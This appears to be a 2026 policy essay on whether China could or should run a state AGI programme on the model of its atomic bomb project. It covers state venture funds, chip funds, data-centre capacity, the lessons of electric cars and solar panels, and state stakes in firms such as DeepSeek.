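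On 9 February, Xi Jinping visited a technology park in Beijing and urged officials to "concentrate strength for major undertakings" and pool the best resources to achieve breakthroughs, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses sci-tech self-reliance in building modern socialist country* (2026). The park houses hundreds of companies that develop chips and AI models, and the city gives them free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a New York Times article.

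Read with the January speech, the February remarks look more like support for funding companies and giving them cheap compute than a call for an AGI programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. Read alone, they do sound like such a call. But Xinhua's report doesn't mention AGI, and Xi's request that officials deal faster with "prominent weaknesses" fits chips much better than AGI.

### Why AGI is a harder target than a bomb

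When China decided to build a nuclear bomb, scientists knew that one could work, because the United States had exploded several, and they knew what success would look like. AGI has no comparable test of success. Eddie Wu of Alibaba and Zhu define it so differently that one could consider the programme finished while the other thought it had barely started.

Officials would probably replace the goal of AGI with something they could measure, such as the size of a cluster or a score on a benchmark. Developers are good at raising benchmark scores, so the programme would hit its target whether or not it got closer to general intelligence. Guaranteed purchases would also need a measurable target. A hospital can write a contract for software that finds 95% of tumours, but nobody knows how to write one for AGI.

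The state could instead set nearer targets, as officials did when they pushed companies to match Anthropic's Mythos. But such targets are clear because an American company has already reached them, which suggests that a state programme would work best for catching up. If an American company built and demonstrated AGI, it would become a clear target, much more like the bomb. But following would be a poor strategy if the first country to build AGI stayed ahead for good.

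Deng Jiaxian, who led the design of China's first atomic bomb, worked in secret for 28 years, and no private company was trying to hire him away. AI researchers, by contrast, can leave whenever a rival offers more. Three well-known DeepSeek researchers went to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. CIW argues that Liang Wenfeng accepted outside investors in June 2026 because of these departures rather than a shortage of chips. He needed a market price for the company so that he could offer staff share options with a clear value.

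A national laboratory would have to match those offers or stop researchers from leaving. A government could stop them more easily than a company could, but doing so would make the job less attractive to the many Chinese-born researchers who work in the United States and could choose to stay there.

AI methods also change faster than public budgets, unlike the physics of the bomb, which did not change while Deng was working on it. A planner who fixed a five-year AGI budget in early 2024 would have put most of it into pre-training. Once the leading developers had moved about half their compute to post-training, the planner would have needed permission to change nearly everything.

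China has backed the wrong kind of AI before. In 2018 SenseTime, which makes face-recognition software and helped the authorities monitor the Uyghur minority, was for a time the world's most valuable AI start-up. Enikos reports that ChatGPT surprised Chinese researchers because they had paid less attention to large language models than Americans had. Public purchasing had rewarded companies for making what the police already knew they wanted. That can't be the whole explanation, since most American companies also missed language models, but a government is unlikely to order something it can't yet imagine using.

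### What state investment in AI has achieved

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and two colleagues (2024) tried to measure what government venture funds did for Chinese AI firms. They began with 1,863 funds. Because 73% of the money went into other funds rather than directly into businesses, they traced ownership records through up to four layers, which let them connect more than 90% of the money to operating businesses. They identified the AI firms by searching business registrations for keywords.

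Between 2000 and 2023, Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms, an average of about $19 million each. The keywords used to identify these firms included "automation" and "big data", so the total covers many that have nothing to do with AGI. The funds had enough money for 13 investments the size of Microsoft's in OpenAI, but they weren't set up to make them. Many have to invest in their own region, and government funds are more active than private ones in poorer provinces.

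State funds chose weaker firms, which at the time of investment had produced about a third as much software as the firms private funds chose. Afterwards the state-backed firms' software output grew by about 500%, faster than that of the privately backed firms. Beraja and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply waste money or give it to friends.

The growth rate makes the state funds look better than it should, though, because their firms started with so few programs. For example, a state-backed firm that went from 10 programs to 60 would have grown by 500%, but a privately backed firm that went from 30 to 120 would still have twice as many programs after growing by only 300%. In the data, too, privately backed firms ended with more software in total. Counting programs also doesn't show whether anyone bought them, and some of the state-backed firms might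 have grown just as fast without the money.

Among firms that received both government and private investment, 71% got the government's money first. Private funds were much more likely to follow when officials had chosen the firm directly than when the money had come through another fund, especially if the firm had produced little software. Officials may know which local firms are promising, and investors may also favour firms that have government support. Beraja and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, and they say it is still unclear whether the returns justify the cost.

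The announced size of state funds is a poor guide to how much they can spend. By 2022 officials had set up 2,107 guidance funds with a combined target of 12.84 trillion yuan, but the funds had raised only about half of that, according to CSET.

Research grants have been even smaller. The AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan divided about $300 million among dozens of projects, which would be $6 million each if there were 50. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the National Natural Science Foundation announced plans to fund six basic research projects on generative AI, according to Luong's (2024) testimony to a US congressional commission.

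Small grants are a sensible way to fund ideas that may not work, and China might benefit from more of them, given Yao's complaint. But they show that the state's science agencies have little practice at making the very large, risky investments an AGI programme would need. State banks may be no better at this. ChinaTalk's Skeptic expects them to prefer mature technologies and doubts they would ever put everything into a moonshot.

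### Chips and data centres

The national chip funds are the closest modern equivalent to a weapons programme because they are large, have backed chosen companies since 2014, and aim to produce something other countries have already made. The first fund supported the whole production chain, from the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC to the equipment supplier NAURA, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

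The results are mixed. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose advanced processor SMIC had made despite US restrictions. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model, which runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Yet after twelve years and three funds, Huawei's coming chips are still far slower than Nvidia's newest, partly because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Without the funds China would probably be further behind, but nobody knows by how much.

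The funds also had a corruption problem. In 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the first fund. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes. He was the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that had received the fund's support. Local governments made mistakes too. In Wuhan, a district government backed Hongxin, a chip company whose factory was to cost 128 billion yuan. The company collapsed without making chips on a commercial scale.

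An AGI programme would be easier to cheat than a chip fund. Engineers can test a chip in an afternoon, and an empty factory is hard to hide for long. A laboratory that spent billions without achieving AGI could always claim, perhaps correctly, that it needed more time.

Many officials backed data centres at once, which left much of the country's new computing power in small, underused clusters in early 2025. Sinolytics blames power supplies in the wrong places, incompatible hardware and inefficient institutions. By August 2026, however, China Electronics News (2026) listed a shortage of compute among the things holding the industry back.

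China can have idle chips and a chip shortage at the same time. A few hundred older chips in a distant city can sit unused while Z.ai delays a model because it can't get enough advanced ones. There are no good national figures on how much capacity is in use. As a hypothetical example, if local data centres had 400,000 chips and used 30% of their capacity, raising that to 60% would add as much computing power as another 120,000 chips running at full capacity. That would be a cheap way to help hospitals and factories, but it wouldn't help frontier developers.

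Better coordination could therefore be useful even without an AGI goal. Central planners could refuse permission for small new data centres and put the best Chinese chips into a few large sites, where companies would compete for computing time. This would give developers much of the benefit of pooled compute without officials having to decide which theory of intelligence is correct.

### Solar panels and electric cars

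Electric cars and solar panels are better examples than chips for supporters of industrial policy. China subsidised purchases of electric cars from 2009 to the end of 2022, and by 2024 its factories made more than 70% of the world's, according to the International Energy Agency. Its share of solar panel production is even higher.

Like solar panels, electric cars already worked when the state began to back them. Customers could compare cars, so subsidies didn't protect a bad model for long. Many firms entered the market, most of them lost money, and a few, such as the privately owned BYD, became very good. Local governments wasted a great deal. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, warns that state investment in advanced technology could produce overcapacity again.

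AI chips, humanoid robots and factory inspection systems are a lot like solar panels, in that each unit gets cheaper as a company makes more and buyers can tell whether it works. The policies used for solar panels could also work well for these products. AGI is a different kind of problem, because a hundred companies that build today's models more cheaply might never find out how to build a much better one.

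One lesson from electric cars is that the state did best when it paid for a result and let firms compete to supply it. For an AGI programme, the nearest equivalent would be prizes or guaranteed purchases for a series of difficult abilities, such as learning a new job from a week of experience. Officials would still have to choose the abilities, but a bad choice would waste one prize rather than the whole programme.

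### What state control could do to the leading firms

DeepSeek is the obvious argument for leaving companies alone. Its parent fund, High-Flyer, paid for all its work until June 2026, according to CIW, so V3, R1 and V4 came out before the state owned a share. DeepSeek did benefit from public universities and cheap electricity, but no official had picked it to win. An official choosing a national champion in 2023 would probably have picked Baidu, iFlytek or a large state institute rather than a hedge fund's research unit.

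Neither the state nor private venture capitalists chose DeepSeek, so its success shows how hard it is for anyone to pick winners. State money doesn't necessarily ruin a developer, though. Local-government funds backed Z.ai early, and it has produced some of the best Chinese models.

How much control comes with the money matters more. In DeepSeek's June funding round, the National AI Industry Investment Fund put in about 1 billion of 51 billion yuan, or 2%. The fund received voting rights and could sell at any time, while private investors received no votes and could not sell for five years. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not independently verify these details. If they are correct, Liang could still easily outvote the state, but few Chinese founders would want to.

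So far there is no sign that this has changed DeepSeek's research. Its practice of publishing its models might cause conflict, however. In July the authorities were reportedly considering limits on foreign access, and an AGI programme would make such limits more likely, because a government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to share it freely. If developers stopped publishing as a result, they could no longer learn from one another's code.

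Fund managers in China seem to worry about interference too. In a field experiment by Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024), cited by Beraja and colleagues, managers rated invented profiles of possible investors, knowing that the researchers would use their answers to match them with real ones. On average they disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. If AI developers feel the same way, a state programme would tend to attract the weaker ones. But the participants managed investment funds, and an AI laboratory that badly needs chips might be more willing to accept government involvement.

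The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the main evidence of what happens when the leadership turns against technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Private investment in Chinese AI fell by about two-thirds between 2021 and 2024. Science Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system* blames the industry's troubles on the crackdown, weak growth and the American trade and technology war. Investors in other countries also cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall the regulators caused.

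The recovery is just as hard to interpret. In February 2025, a week after Xi met Liang and other business leaders, Alibaba announced that it would spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure in three years than it had on all capital investment in the previous ten. The meeting had made the political risk look smaller, but DeepSeek's success a few weeks earlier had also given Alibaba a good reason to spend.

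Unlike the earlier crackdown, an AGI programme would favour technology companies, but both depend on officials being able to tell private firms what to do. Enikos reports that at the February meeting Xi told the entrepreneurs to "unify their thinking" and "serve the country". A founder who reorganised his company around a state AGI goal would be at serious risk if the leadership changed its mind, as the delegates of 2023 did within a year.

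Founders may have less choice about this than they used to. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data provider Zerone cited by Chen. The figure leaves out what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits, and by June 2026 start-ups were raising money quickly again. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, describes a boom in which a start-up passed a valuation of $1 billion almost every week. But if most of the money behind that boom comes from the state, a start-up that falls out with officials has few other investors to turn to.
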